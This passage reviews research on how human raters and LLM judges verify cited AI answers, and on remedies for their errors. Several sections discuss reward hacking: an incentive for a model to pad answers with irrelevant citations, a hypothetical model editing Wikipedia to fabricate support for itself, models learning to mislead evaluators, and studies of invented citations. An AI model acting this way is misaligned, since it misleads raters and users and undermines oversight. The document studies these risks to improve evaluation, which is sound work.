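The formula has no term for truth, so an accurate answer gets a higher score only if raters tend to prefer it. Nakano and colleagues' contractors also rated how trustworthy the sources were and how well those sources supported each claim, but training used only the final comparison. Each judgement took about ten minutes and was reduced to one of three values: better, worse or equal.

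The scores did lead to answers that people liked more. Raters preferred the highest-scoring of 64 answers to a single unselected answer 68 per cent of the time. For reinforcement learning without this selection, the figure was 58 per cent.

### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose three raters each have to pick the more accurate of two answers, and each is right with probability p. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability:

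p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. Raters who are each right 65 per cent of the time reach a correct majority about 72 per cent of the time. But if all three see the same misleading passage and each is then right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 35 per cent of the time.

| Each rater is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of nine is right | Accurate answer's lead in score |
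|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 72% | 83% | +0.62 |
| 40% | 35% | 27% | −0.41 |

The last column comes from the preference formula. When raters choose the accurate answer 65 per cent of the time, the reward model learns to score it higher, but by a smaller margin than if raters made no mistakes. At 40 per cent, it learns to score the inaccurate answer higher. Collecting more verdicts of the same kind would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

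Raters who see the same passage tend to make the same errors, even if they never communicate. If one of them is wrong, the passage is more likely to be misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too. Suppose one pair of answers in five comes with a misleading passage that leaves each rater right 40 per cent of the time, and raters are right about 71 per cent of the time on the other pairs. The average rater is then right 65 per cent of the time. As more raters see the same passages, the accuracy of their majority vote would level off at 80 per cent, because the majority would nearly always be wrong about the pairs with misleading passages. If the raters' errors were independent, it would approach 100 per cent.

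Keeping only unanimous verdicts would not solve the problem. On the pairs with a misleading passage, three raters would all agree 28 per cent of the time, and about three-quarters of those verdicts would be wrong.

In Jain and colleagues' first experiment, majority votes were right 80.6 per cent of the time, but a majority vote of three independent raters with the same individual accuracy would have been right 84 per cent of the time. If at least three people checked each sentence, they probably made some of the same errors. Misleading search results could have caused these shared errors, but so could sentences that are hard for everyone.

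A small workforce can also repeat the same errors throughout a dataset. Nakano and colleagues had 56 contractors, but five of them supplied about half of the data, so one person's habit of trusting a certain kind of source could affect thousands of comparisons.

### Errors in comparing models

Developers also use verdicts to measure how accurate a model is. If a share a of its answers is correct, and raters accept correct answers at rate H and wrong ones at rate F, the share they accept is:

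aH + (1 − a)F

Suppose one model gives no citations and answers 75 per cent of questions correctly. Raters accept 90 per cent of its correct answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones, so it appears to be 75 per cent accurate. A second model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly, but its citations lead raters to accept 95 per cent of its correct answers and 65 per cent of its wrong ones, so it appears to be 86 per cent accurate. A developer relying on these ratings would choose the second model, even though it is less accurate.

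A developer who knows H and F can recover the true accuracy by subtracting F from the measured rate and dividing by H − F. For the second model, that gives 0.21/0.30, or 70 per cent. But the developer has to estimate H and F separately for each model, using answers whose accuracy is already known, because the models' citations may affect raters differently.

Researchers can also remove the citations from a model's answers. Nakano and colleagues did this when they compared their model's answers with popular answers from Reddit, which usually lack citations. They hired new contractors and told them to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious. The contractors preferred the model's answers 69 per cent of the time.

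### Answers with support that are still false

For the comparisons that trained the model, Nakano and colleagues asked contractors to judge whether a reliable source or common knowledge backed each claim. They did not ask contractors to research whether an answer was true, because they considered that too difficult and subjective. Even with this narrower question and detailed instructions, two contractors agreed on their overall preference only 73 per cent of the time.

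The researchers warned that this procedure rewards a model for choosing quotations that raters will find convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They also considered a more extreme case, in which a model that could fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a source for its own answer. The rater would then face the same problem as with pages planted by people. Reinforcement learning would probably encourage such edits if the model ever tried making them. The researchers rated this risk as very low because their model could only search and follow links.

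Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) tried to make checking easier in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. GopherCite, their system at DeepMind, gave each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a page found through Google. Raters decided whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it, meaning that the quotation convinced them the whole answer was true. They then chose between two answers, and the researchers trained the reward model on 33,242 such pairs.

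The researchers gave the raters and the reward model only the quotation, not the page it came from, so neither could detect a contradiction in the next paragraph. The raters' verdicts had also influenced the answering model earlier, when the researchers trained it to imitate answers that raters had judged both plausible and supported.

Menick and colleagues also had raters judge correct answers paired with evidence of varying quality, as a comparison for GopherCite's answers. Three raters judged each answer, and the majority decided.

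| Evidence shown with a correct answer | Rated plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| Paragraph that annotators had chosen | 83.5% |
| Sentence with the most similar wording | 51.3% |
| First sentence of the article | 19.1% |
| Random sentence from the article | 3.5% |

These raters rarely accepted irrelevant evidence, even when the answer was correct. The researchers had shown them the text and asked them directly whether it supported the answer.

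GopherCite's best version gave plausible and supported answers to 80 per cent of ordinary factual questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract false answers, raters judged 59.3 per cent of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2 per cent were both truthful and informative. For example, asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

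The raters' comments suggest they knew such answers weren't literally true. The researchers blame the task as well as the raters. It is hard to find a page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model that must always quote something has little to quote for the true answer. In the paper's summary, the researchers warn that "not all claims supported by evidence are true".

### The incentive to add citations

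If raters reward irrelevant citations, training should produce more of them. The following calculation gives a reason to expect this but doesn't show that it happens.

Suppose a claim earns 1 point with a supporting citation, 0.9 with an irrelevant one and 0 without a citation. Suppose also that the model can find a supporting page for 60 per cent of its claims.

| What the model does | Average reward |
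|---|---|
| Cites a page only if it supports the claim | 0.60 |
| Cites a supporting page if it finds one, and an irrelevant page otherwise | 0.96 |
| Always cites an irrelevant page without looking for support | 0.90 |

Training would strongly favour citing something every time. The model would gain only 0.06 points by looking for support, and a limit on the number of searches could easily cancel that gain. To stop the model from adding an irrelevant citation when a search fails, an irrelevant citation has to earn less than no citation. A larger reward for supporting citations would encourage more searching but would not solve this problem.

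The argument depends on raters giving credit for irrelevant citations. Some people seem to do this, since irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with winning as supporting ones in the votes that Miroyan and colleagues analysed, but this is only a correlation. Menick and colleagues' raters gave almost no credit for random sentences. The incentive is therefore probably strongest when people vote on their overall impression without opening the sources.

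*Reward hacking* usually means that a model earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) includes cases in which a model learns to please human evaluators instead of doing the real task. Training on human approval can also increase raters' errors, because models can learn to mislead the people who evaluate them even if nobody intends it.

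### A test with invented citations

The closest test of the argument concerns citations to works that don't exist. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked 12 versions of openly available models 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The versions covered the stages of training from the base model, which has only learned to predict text, to the finished assistant.

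On questions about real but little-cited works, an estimated 4.8 per cent of base models' answers contained an invented citation, compared with 56.7 per cent of finished models' answers. Part of this rise reflects more citing, because base models seldom cited anything. Most of the rise had happened by the end of the first training stage after the base model, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Training on preferences comes later, so a reward for pleasing raters can't directly explain that part of the rise, although raters may have helped to choose the examples.

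Naboulsi also varied the instructions. Among models trained beyond the base stage, asking for citations raised the share of answers with an invented citation from 34 to 74 per cent. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations raised it only to about 45 per cent, so length was not the main cause. These models may have been following the instruction to cite something. Three base models invented fewer citations when asked to cite, but a fourth, added later, invented more.

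Another experiment simulated an evaluator that judged answers only by surface features of their citations, such as number and format, and not by whether the cited works existed. It chose the finished model's answer over the base model's 86 per cent of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 52 per cent, and nearly all the comparisons were ties. The preference therefore came from the number of citations rather than how scholarly they looked. This shows what a reward based on counting sources would encourage, but it does not show that human raters judge the same way.

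Naboulsi expected invented citations to increase most on questions about little-cited works, where a real source exists but the model probably can't recall it, but the increase was not significantly larger there. Naboulsi concludes that invented citations may be a form of reward hacking, but that proving this would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

More citations don't make each one more reliable. In a part of their audit that covered 32 academic and professional fields, Rao and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 gave about 46 web addresses per question, and 8.5 per cent of them did not work. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about 11 per question, and 4.2 per cent did not work.

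### How well automated checks agree with people

Developers can now ask a language model, called an LLM judge, whether a cited passage supports a claim. This costs much less than hiring people, but studies have found different levels of agreement between LLM judges and humans.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison. Human judges and GPT-4o labelled the same 6,742 pairs of an answer sentence and a cited passage as full, partial or no support. They agreed on 56 per cent of the pairs. Chance alone would produce about 34 per cent agreement, given how often each used the three labels, so kappa is only about 0.33.

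GPT-4o was more lenient than the human judges, choosing "no support" for 18 per cent of the pairs, compared with their 35 per cent. However, the human judges weren't always right. One decided that a sentence about Taylor Swift's relationships with both Jake Gyllenhaal and Joe Jonas had full support, although the extract that the paper prints covers only Gyllenhaal. GPT-4o called the support partial. Another person re-examined 537 pairs and agreed more with GPT-4o (kappa 0.27) than with the original human judges (0.07), but agreement was low in both cases.

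For another 4,165 pairs, the human judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72 per cent. These pairs came from different topics, which may account for some of the rise. But if the judges adopted the labels they saw, they also adopted GPT-4o's errors, and the higher agreement does not mean that the labels were more accurate.

Other studies cover more specialised material. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested clinical claims paired with word-for-word quotations, and *GANDR* (2026) tested legal claims with a four-way label. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) had researchers check 80 claims from long reports, and *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared several LLM judges with human annotators.

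| Study | What the judge assessed | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Verifiable by Construction* | Clinical claims and exact quotations | About 89 to 91% |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | Claims in AI search answers | 80 to 90% with one annotator |
| *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* | Whether a citation supports a claim | 75% |
| Thakur and colleagues | Answer sentences and web passages | 56% |
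| *GANDR* | Legal claims, with four labels | 46% |

Agreement was highest where the judge only had to compare a claim with a short quotation, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show that this was why. In *GANDR*, the two human annotators agreed 88.5 per cent of the time, so the tool's low agreement figure doesn't just reflect a hard task. The tool often agreed with them that support was lacking but chose a different label for the problem.

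The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. In 85 per cent of the disagreements about full support in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, the judge accepted a claim that the researchers did not. In the audit of AI search, by contrast, GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator considered supported.

### Automated checks as rewards

Some developers now use these checks during training. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a model that writes long research reports. The training process splits each report into claims, and an LLM judge compares every claim with the snippets it cites. Full support earns 1 point, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. A claim without a citation earns 0 if the judge marks it as needing one, and 1 otherwise. A separate part of the reward falls when the model cites a source it did not retrieve.

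Under this part of the scoring, an irrelevant citation never earns more than no citation, and it earns less if the claim did not need one. This removes the incentive in the earlier example as long as the judge recognises irrelevant snippets, but a lenient judge would restore some of it. With these point values, GPT-4o's labels in Thakur and colleagues' study would give an average reward of 0.64, compared with 0.53 for the human labels on the same passages.

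Leniency may matter less when the aim is only to rank models, because a judge that is equally lenient to every system leaves the order unchanged. GPT-4o and the human judges ranked the systems in a similar order (rank correlation above 0.79), although they often disagreed about individual sentences. In training, however, a model can learn which kinds of weak citation the judge accepts and produce more of them.

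*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model to find the paper that a published author cited in a given passage. The model makes eight attempts at each passage, and an automatic check rewards those that choose the author's source, so no judge has to decide whether a paper supports the passage. This check is easy to apply consistently, but it treats the author's choice as correct. It therefore gives full reward for matching a poor citation and none for finding a different paper that supports the passage equally well.

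Rao and colleagues tested a simpler check that requires no retraining. They gave three models a tool for testing whether web addresses worked and let them correct their answers. The share of addresses that did not work fell from 4.9–16.0 per cent to below 1 per cent. The tool doesn't check whether a working page supports the claim, so a model could pass by replacing an invented address with a real but irrelevant one.

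An automated judge can also change its standard while it is in use. Naboulsi's judge, a language model with web search, assessed 31,980 citations. It labelled 37 per cent of the first 16,500 as fabricated, but 49 per cent of the next 7,500 and 50 per cent of the rest, although the mix of citations had hardly changed. It checked fewer sources during the middle period and then returned to its earlier level of checking, but its verdicts stayed harsher. Naboulsi could not establish why. If a developer had used this judge to reward a model in training, the model would have received less credit for the same citations later in training. A majority vote among copies of the judge might not have revealed the change.

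## Ways to help verifiers recognise bad evidence

Automated checks also make errors, so developers still have reason to help people judge evidence well. Developers can do this before the verifier sees a passage, while the verifier searches and reads, or when the verifier gives a verdict, and the remedies below roughly follow that order.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Check passages for sufficiency | What the verifier sees | Tests on AI models |
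| Search for and against the claim | What the verifier sees | Indirect evidence from people |
| Label unreliable sources | How the verifier reads | Randomised trial with people |
| Teach people to investigate sources | How the verifier reads | Many trials with people |
| Allow "cannot tell" and ask for the decisive sentence | How the verifier answers | Annotation projects and tests on AI models |
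| Insert items with known answers | How the developer uses the verdict | A proposal that borrows a method from experiments |

### Checking passages before showing them

*Sufficient Context* describes a classifier that a search system could run before it displays anything. The classifier is a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with instructions based on the paper's definition of sufficiency and one worked example. It reads the question and the passages, but not the correct answer, and labels the passages sufficient or insufficient. The definition allows a reader to combine facts but not to guess. For example, a passage that says where Bob's mother was born is insufficient for answering where Bob was born. The passages would be sufficient if they also said that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

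The researchers labelled 115 sets of passages by hand. To make the test difficult, they included text that was closely related to the question but insufficient to answer it. The classifier agreed with their labels on 93 per cent of the sets. Its published precision and recall imply that it rated 58 of the 62 sufficient sets as sufficient, along with 4 of the 53 insufficient ones. A smaller, cheaper model accepted the same number of sufficient sets but also about ten insufficient ones.

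The paper tested how the classifier's labels could help AI models, not human readers. We can roughly estimate the effect on people from Goyal and colleagues' results, in which a useful second passage added 5 percentage points to an accuracy of 73 per cent and a useless one subtracted 8. The table applies the classifier's error rates to these figures.

| Searches that find a useful passage | Accuracy if the system shows every passage | Accuracy if it shows only what the classifier passes |
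|---|---|---|
| 31% | 69.0% | 74.0% |
| 50% | 71.5% | 75.0% |
| 90% | 76.7% | 77.1% |
| 98% | 77.7% | 77.6% |

The first row uses a figure from *Accelerating Inference of Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Sparse Context Selection* (2024), in which raters judged 31 per cent of 500 retrieved passages relevant. In this estimate, the classifier improves accuracy unless more than about 96 per cent of searches find something useful. The estimate treats "useful" and "sufficient" as the same, and the differences between Goyal and colleagues' groups are uncertain.

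The classifier doesn't protect against misleading passages, because they can meet the paper's definition of sufficiency. Suppose that, of 100 searches, 50 return passages that settle the claim correctly, 10 return passages that settle it wrongly and 40 return insufficient passages. The classifier would pass about 47, 9 and 3 of these respectively, so misleading results would rise from 10 to about 16 per cent of what the verifier sees. Verifiers who knew that a system had checked the passages might also read them less critically.

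Withholding every insufficient passage would also discard partial evidence. The AI models in the paper answered 35 to 62 per cent of questions correctly even when the passages were insufficient, mostly because they had learned the answer in training. The researchers therefore combined the classifier's label with the model's own confidence to decide when the model should answer, instead of making it decline whenever the label was "insufficient". This raised the share of correct answers among those given by up to 10 per cent. For a human verifier, a system could show the passage with a note about what is missing, such as "no count of Neptune's moons found". This is only a proposal, but the verifier would then know what to search for next.

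### Searching for and against the claim

A search that uses a claim's own wording tends to find pages that repeat the claim. A system could run a second search for evidence against the claim, then show both sets of results.

Suppose a search for support succeeds 90 per cent of the time if a claim is true and 60 per cent of the time if it is false, because unreliable sites repeat false claims. Finding support has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which should raise belief from 50 to 60 per cent. Suppose also that a search for a denial succeeds 5 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 70 per cent of the time if it is false, independently of the first search. Then:

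- support and no denial: (0.90 × 0.95)/(0.60 × 0.30) = 4.75, so belief should rise to 83 per cent
- support and a denial: (0.90 × 0.05)/(0.60 × 0.70) = 0.11, so belief should fall to 10 per cent

The second search is useful because it would probably have found a denial if the claim were false. It is less useful in a data void, where a search probably wouldn't find a denial even of a false claim. If a search found a denial of a false claim only 10 per cent of the time, finding support and no denial should raise belief to just 61 per cent, barely more than the support alone would.

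The evidence from human studies is indirect. Perez and colleagues' readers did no better with competing selections than with a neutral one, but excerpts from both sides helped readers in Parrish and colleagues' first experiment. Neither experiment used a live search, and in both the text contained the correct answer.

Showing one passage for each side can also make a settled question look open. If 17 studies find that a treatment does nothing and three find a benefit, one quotation from each side hides the imbalance. A fairer display would state how many sources each side has and count pages that repeat the same original report as one source. Yousif and colleagues found that people discount repetition very little by themselves, so it makes sense for the system to group the copies.

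### Why better retrieval is not enough

Better search can correct only the errors that poor search caused. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* measured how many errors remain when the evidence is easy to find. It tested a small language model rather than people, using 293 claims from FEVER, from a harder version of FEVER, and from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims. In one condition, the model searched small collections that held only evidence the datasets' annotators had selected.

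The model made 62 errors on claims for which evidence existed. In 56 of them, the passages it read contained the complete evidence. In two others, the system had dropped part of the evidence, and the remaining four were technical failures.

The researchers built these collections to make almost any search succeed, so 56 of 62 is not an estimate for ordinary searches. When the model had to search all of Wikipedia or large archives of web pages, errors on claims with evidence rose to 90.

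| What happened to the evidence | Errors with selected evidence | Errors with full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| Found, but partly dropped before the model read it | 2 | 3 |
| Complete, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |

For real-world claims, the two columns define "complete" differently. In the full collections, evidence counts as complete if the model received text from every web page the annotators had cited, even if that text left out the relevant sentence. Retrieval was clearly a serious problem there, but errors of judgement would have remained even with a perfect search.

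Searching for longer didn't solve the problem. The researchers also tested an agent that chose its own searches. On 714 further claims, it made almost nine calls to the model per claim instead of about one and was 1.5 points less accurate, though this difference could be due to chance.

The system made more errors on claims labelled "not enough information" when the small collections held related text that didn't settle the claim. For 39 of these claims, the collections contained nothing about the subject, and the system got only one wrong. For another 26, they held sentences about a closely related claim, and the system got 15 wrong. Nearly all of these errors were definite verdicts of "supported" or "refuted".

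People may not make these errors in the same proportions, but a better search alone was not enough for Si and colleagues' participants either, and highlights did not measurably help Goyal and colleagues' participants.

### Labelling unreliable sources

A label can warn a reader about a source before the reader opens it. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of such labels in the United States in May and June 2020. The researchers offered randomly chosen people an incentive to install NewsGuard's browser extension, which put coloured shields beside links in search results and social media feeds. Green meant reliable, red unreliable, grey user-generated content and gold satire. Of the people offered the incentive, 95 per cent installed the extension and 80 per cent still had it running in the last week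 of the trial.

After about three weeks, the labels had no measurable effect on average. Among the 3,337 people who completed the second survey, those who had received the offer were as likely as the others to believe popular false claims about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The survey was large enough to rule out effects of more than about 0.07 standard deviations. Browsing records from 968 people showed no significant shift from unreliable to reliable news sites.

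More than 65 per cent of these people had not visited an unreliable news site in the weeks before the trial, so they had few bad habits to change. Among the tenth with the least reliable news diets, the average reliability score of the news they read rose by 5.4 per cent during the trial. It was 8.6 per cent higher in the two weeks after the free extension stopped working, possibly because people had learned which sites to avoid. The researchers added this analysis after finding no overall effect, so it is only suggestive.

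The trial measured news habits and general beliefs, but participants did not have to check a claim with labelled evidence beside it. A label might help more when someone is already deciding which page to believe. The paper cites earlier experiments in which expert ratings next to a mock article influenced how true its claim seemed.

Readers may also overlook labels. In *The effect of news labels on perceived credibility*, Peacock, Masullo and Stroud (2022) ran two online experiments with labels on news stories. Readers paid little attention to the labels, which didn't change how credible the stories seemed. People remembered a label better when it explained what type of story they were reading.

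Labels can also affect how people judge pages without them. Popular Science's *The biggest consumers of fake news may benefit from this one tech* describes a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which marking some articles as false made unmarked articles more believable, though these might not have been checked. Suppose 80 of 100 articles are true. If fact-checkers examine all of them and mark the 20 false ones, an unmarked article is certain to be true. If they examine only a random tenth, they will mark about two false articles, and an unmarked article will have an 82 per cent chance of being true, only slightly above the original 80. Readers who don't know how many articles were examined can't tell how much to trust the unmarked ones. Labelling the unexamined articles "not checked" would at least show readers which ones they were.

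A rating for a whole site would also miss a defect in a single page, such as the outdated moon count in the 2010 textbook.

### Teaching people to investigate sources

Lateral reading means leaving an unfamiliar page to look up its source on other sites. For example, searching for the Foundation to Battle Injustice could turn up reports of the sanctions against it. Researchers developed the method by observing professional fact-checkers.

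In *Judging a text by its author*, Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025) combined 64 controlled studies of training in source evaluation, with 17,120 participants in total. They measured effects with Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between trained and untrained groups in standard deviations.

| Training | Outcome | Average effect (g) | Range expected in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All approaches | All outcomes | 0.42 | −0.33 to 1.17 |
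| Lateral reading | All outcomes | 0.55 | −0.34 to 1.44 |
| All approaches | Search behaviour | 0.51 | −0.42 to 1.43 |
| All approaches | Judgements of credibility | 0.29 | −0.28 to 0.87 |

An effect of 0.55 means the average person with training does better than about 71 per cent of people without it. For judgements of credibility, the figure is about 61 per cent. Training therefore seems to change how people search more than it improves their conclusions. The ranges are wide, so a new course could help a lot, make no difference or do slight harm. Most of the studies took place in schools or universities, so the averages may not apply to paid raters.

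One of the longer courses, tested in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021), consisted of six one-hour lessons that high school teachers gave over three months. According to a summary on the authors' website, students who took the course became significantly better at judging the credibility of digital content.

Shorter training has had weaker effects. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a randomised trial with 2,666 adults in Germany. One group learned lateral reading, and another learned to search for evidence about specific claims. Both became slightly better at telling credible from unreliable information, but not all improvements were statistically significant. Two weeks later, all groups had improved, even the one without training, and the differences between them were no longer significant.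 Lateral reading had lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, while searching for evidence about claims had raised trust in trustworthy ones.

In *Investigating the Long-Term Impact of Misinformation Interventions in Upper Secondary Education*, a study of 459 students, a workshop on fact-checking skills did not significantly improve judgements of credible and misleading news, and students did not report using digital verification tools more often. Search tips also had limited impact in the experiment by Elsweiler and colleagues, who suggest that an interface that encourages people to review results thoroughly could lead to better queries.

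Taking a test soon after training may help its effects last. *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest* tested a training video about untrustworthy social media posts, not lateral reading. People who took a test straight after the video did 0.42 standard deviations better than untrained people 48 hours later. People whose first test came after 48 hours did no better than untrained people (a difference of 0.01). The researchers found similar results with a training game and concluded that the immediate test strengthened memory of the lesson.

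People's ratings of their own skills are a poor measure of whether training works. In *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience*, people who took the MediaWise for Seniors course rated themselves higher on all six skills it taught, while a control group's ratings stayed the same. The researchers also tested how well participants classified headlines, which is closer to what verifiers do.

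Advising people to "search for it" is risky because searching online made people more likely to believe false stories in experiments by Aslett and colleagues. The German trial found no such effect. Lateral reading may avoid some data voids because the verifier searches for the source's name rather than the distinctive words of its story, but the trial's published summary doesn't report a test of that explanation.

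### Changing what the verifier has to answer

A "cannot tell" option lets verifiers report insufficient evidence when they would otherwise have to guess, but it may need a reason to use it. Suppose a correct verdict earns one point, a wrong verdict loses w points and "cannot tell" earns nothing. A verifier whose preferred verdict has a probability p of being right should give that verdict only if:

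p > w / (1 + w)

The threshold is 50 per cent if a wrong verdict loses one point and 75 per cent if it loses three. At 50 per cent, "cannot tell" is never the better choice, because one of the two verdicts is always at least that likely.

A confidence scale can also record doubt if it is scored properly. *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* asked people to rate a post's validity from 1 to 6. A correct rating scored 1 at the end of the scale and 0.6 next to the middle, while the corresponding wrong ratings scored 0 and 0.4. This is a reasonable way to measure accuracy, but paying people by these scores would reward overconfidence. Someone who is 60 per cent sure would average 0.60 points with an extreme rating and 0.52 with a cautious one. Subtracting the square of the error from 1 would correct this, because the extreme rating would still average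 0.60 but the cautious one would average 0.76.

Offering "inconclusive" as a third answer does little to protect people from misleading passages. Pogacar and colleagues gave students this option, but showing them mostly wrong search results hardly changed how often they chose it. Retrieved passages of any kind can also make "don't know" answers less common, at least from AI models. In *Sufficient Context*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1 per cent of questions without retrieved passages but only 52 per cent with them. Some of that drop was useful, because the passages often contained the answer, but the models tested also gave many wrong answers when the passages were insufficient.

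Another change is to ask verifiers to mark the sentence that settles the claim. This makes them look for decisive evidence and lets a second person check the verdict quickly. It doesn't guarantee that the evidence is sufficient, as the gaps in FEVER's selected sentences show. Some claims need more than one sentence of evidence, so the form must accept several.

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* shows that enforcing such a requirement in software can introduce errors. Its system accepted "supported" or "refuted" only if the model had marked at least one passage as pointing the same way. Otherwise, it changed the verdict to "not enough information". With the selected evidence, this rule changed nine verdicts. It made three correct verdicts wrong, corrected one wrong verdict, and replaced five wrong verdicts with another wrong verdict.

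In two cases, the model correctly judged that two passages together supported a claim, but the rule rejected the verdict because neither passage was enough alone. In other cases, the model's reasoning and the passages it marked contradicted its verdict. For example, it correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted a claim about Labor Day but then entered "supported". The rule detected the contradiction but changed the answer to "not enough information" instead of "refuted".

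A stricter rule, which applied to claims containing a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", did more harm. It added a second check of whether the passages established who had said what and when. This check changed ten verdicts, seven of which had been correct. One claim was checked only because the software mistook "states" for a verb in a sentence about revenue going to Nigerian states.

These results again concern a machine, but they suggest a better design for people. If the marked sentence conflicts with the verdict, the form could return the item to the verifier and ask about the conflict. Automatically changing the verdict to "cannot tell" would discard a judgement that the verifier could easily correct.

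### Measuring each rater's errors

Developers can mix items with known answers into a rater's ordinary work. Researchers do something similar in experiments. Irons and colleagues, for example, deliberately made about 30 per cent of their AI answers wrong. To measure how raters handle bad evidence, a developer would need separate test items with sufficient, partial, irrelevant and misleading passages, since a rater may spot one kind of defect and miss another.

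The results can show how much weight each verdict deserves. If a rater accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, their acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 3 and should raise belief that an answer is correct from 50 to 75 per cent. If another rater accepts 60 per cent of correct answers and 50 per cent of wrong ones, the ratio is 1.2 and belief should rise only to 55 per cent. These weights can't correct errors that all the raters share, but misleading test items would show how often those errors occur.

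Measuring a rater's error rate reliably takes many test items. If a rater wrongly accepts 30 per cent of partial evidence, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points with 20 items and 10 points with 81. At two and a half minutes each, 81 items would take more than three hours and cover only one kind of defect. Combining results on 20 items from each of 50 raters would reduce the group's margin to about 3 points, provided the items were varied enough, but the estimate for each rater would remain imprecise.

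The items are also hard to build. Three raters judged each of the 500 passages for *Accelerating Inference of Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Sparse Context Selection*, and all three agreed on only 351. A developer who kept only the unanimous cases would probably lose the hardest ones and underestimate the raters' errors. In that study, a specialist examined the disputed cases instead. Developers can also start with sufficient evidence and remove a necessary fact, as Atanasova and colleagues did, and then have people confirm that the remaining evidence no longer settles the claim.

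Test items should look like the rest of the work and contain a similar share of wrong answers. If raters see far more bad evidence than usual, they may become more suspicious and reject correct answers, which would change the behaviour the developer is trying to measure. Test items with immediate feedback could also give raters practice after training. A trial could give one group of newly trained raters these items straight away and another group the same items two weeks later, then compare their error rates on new claims after a month.
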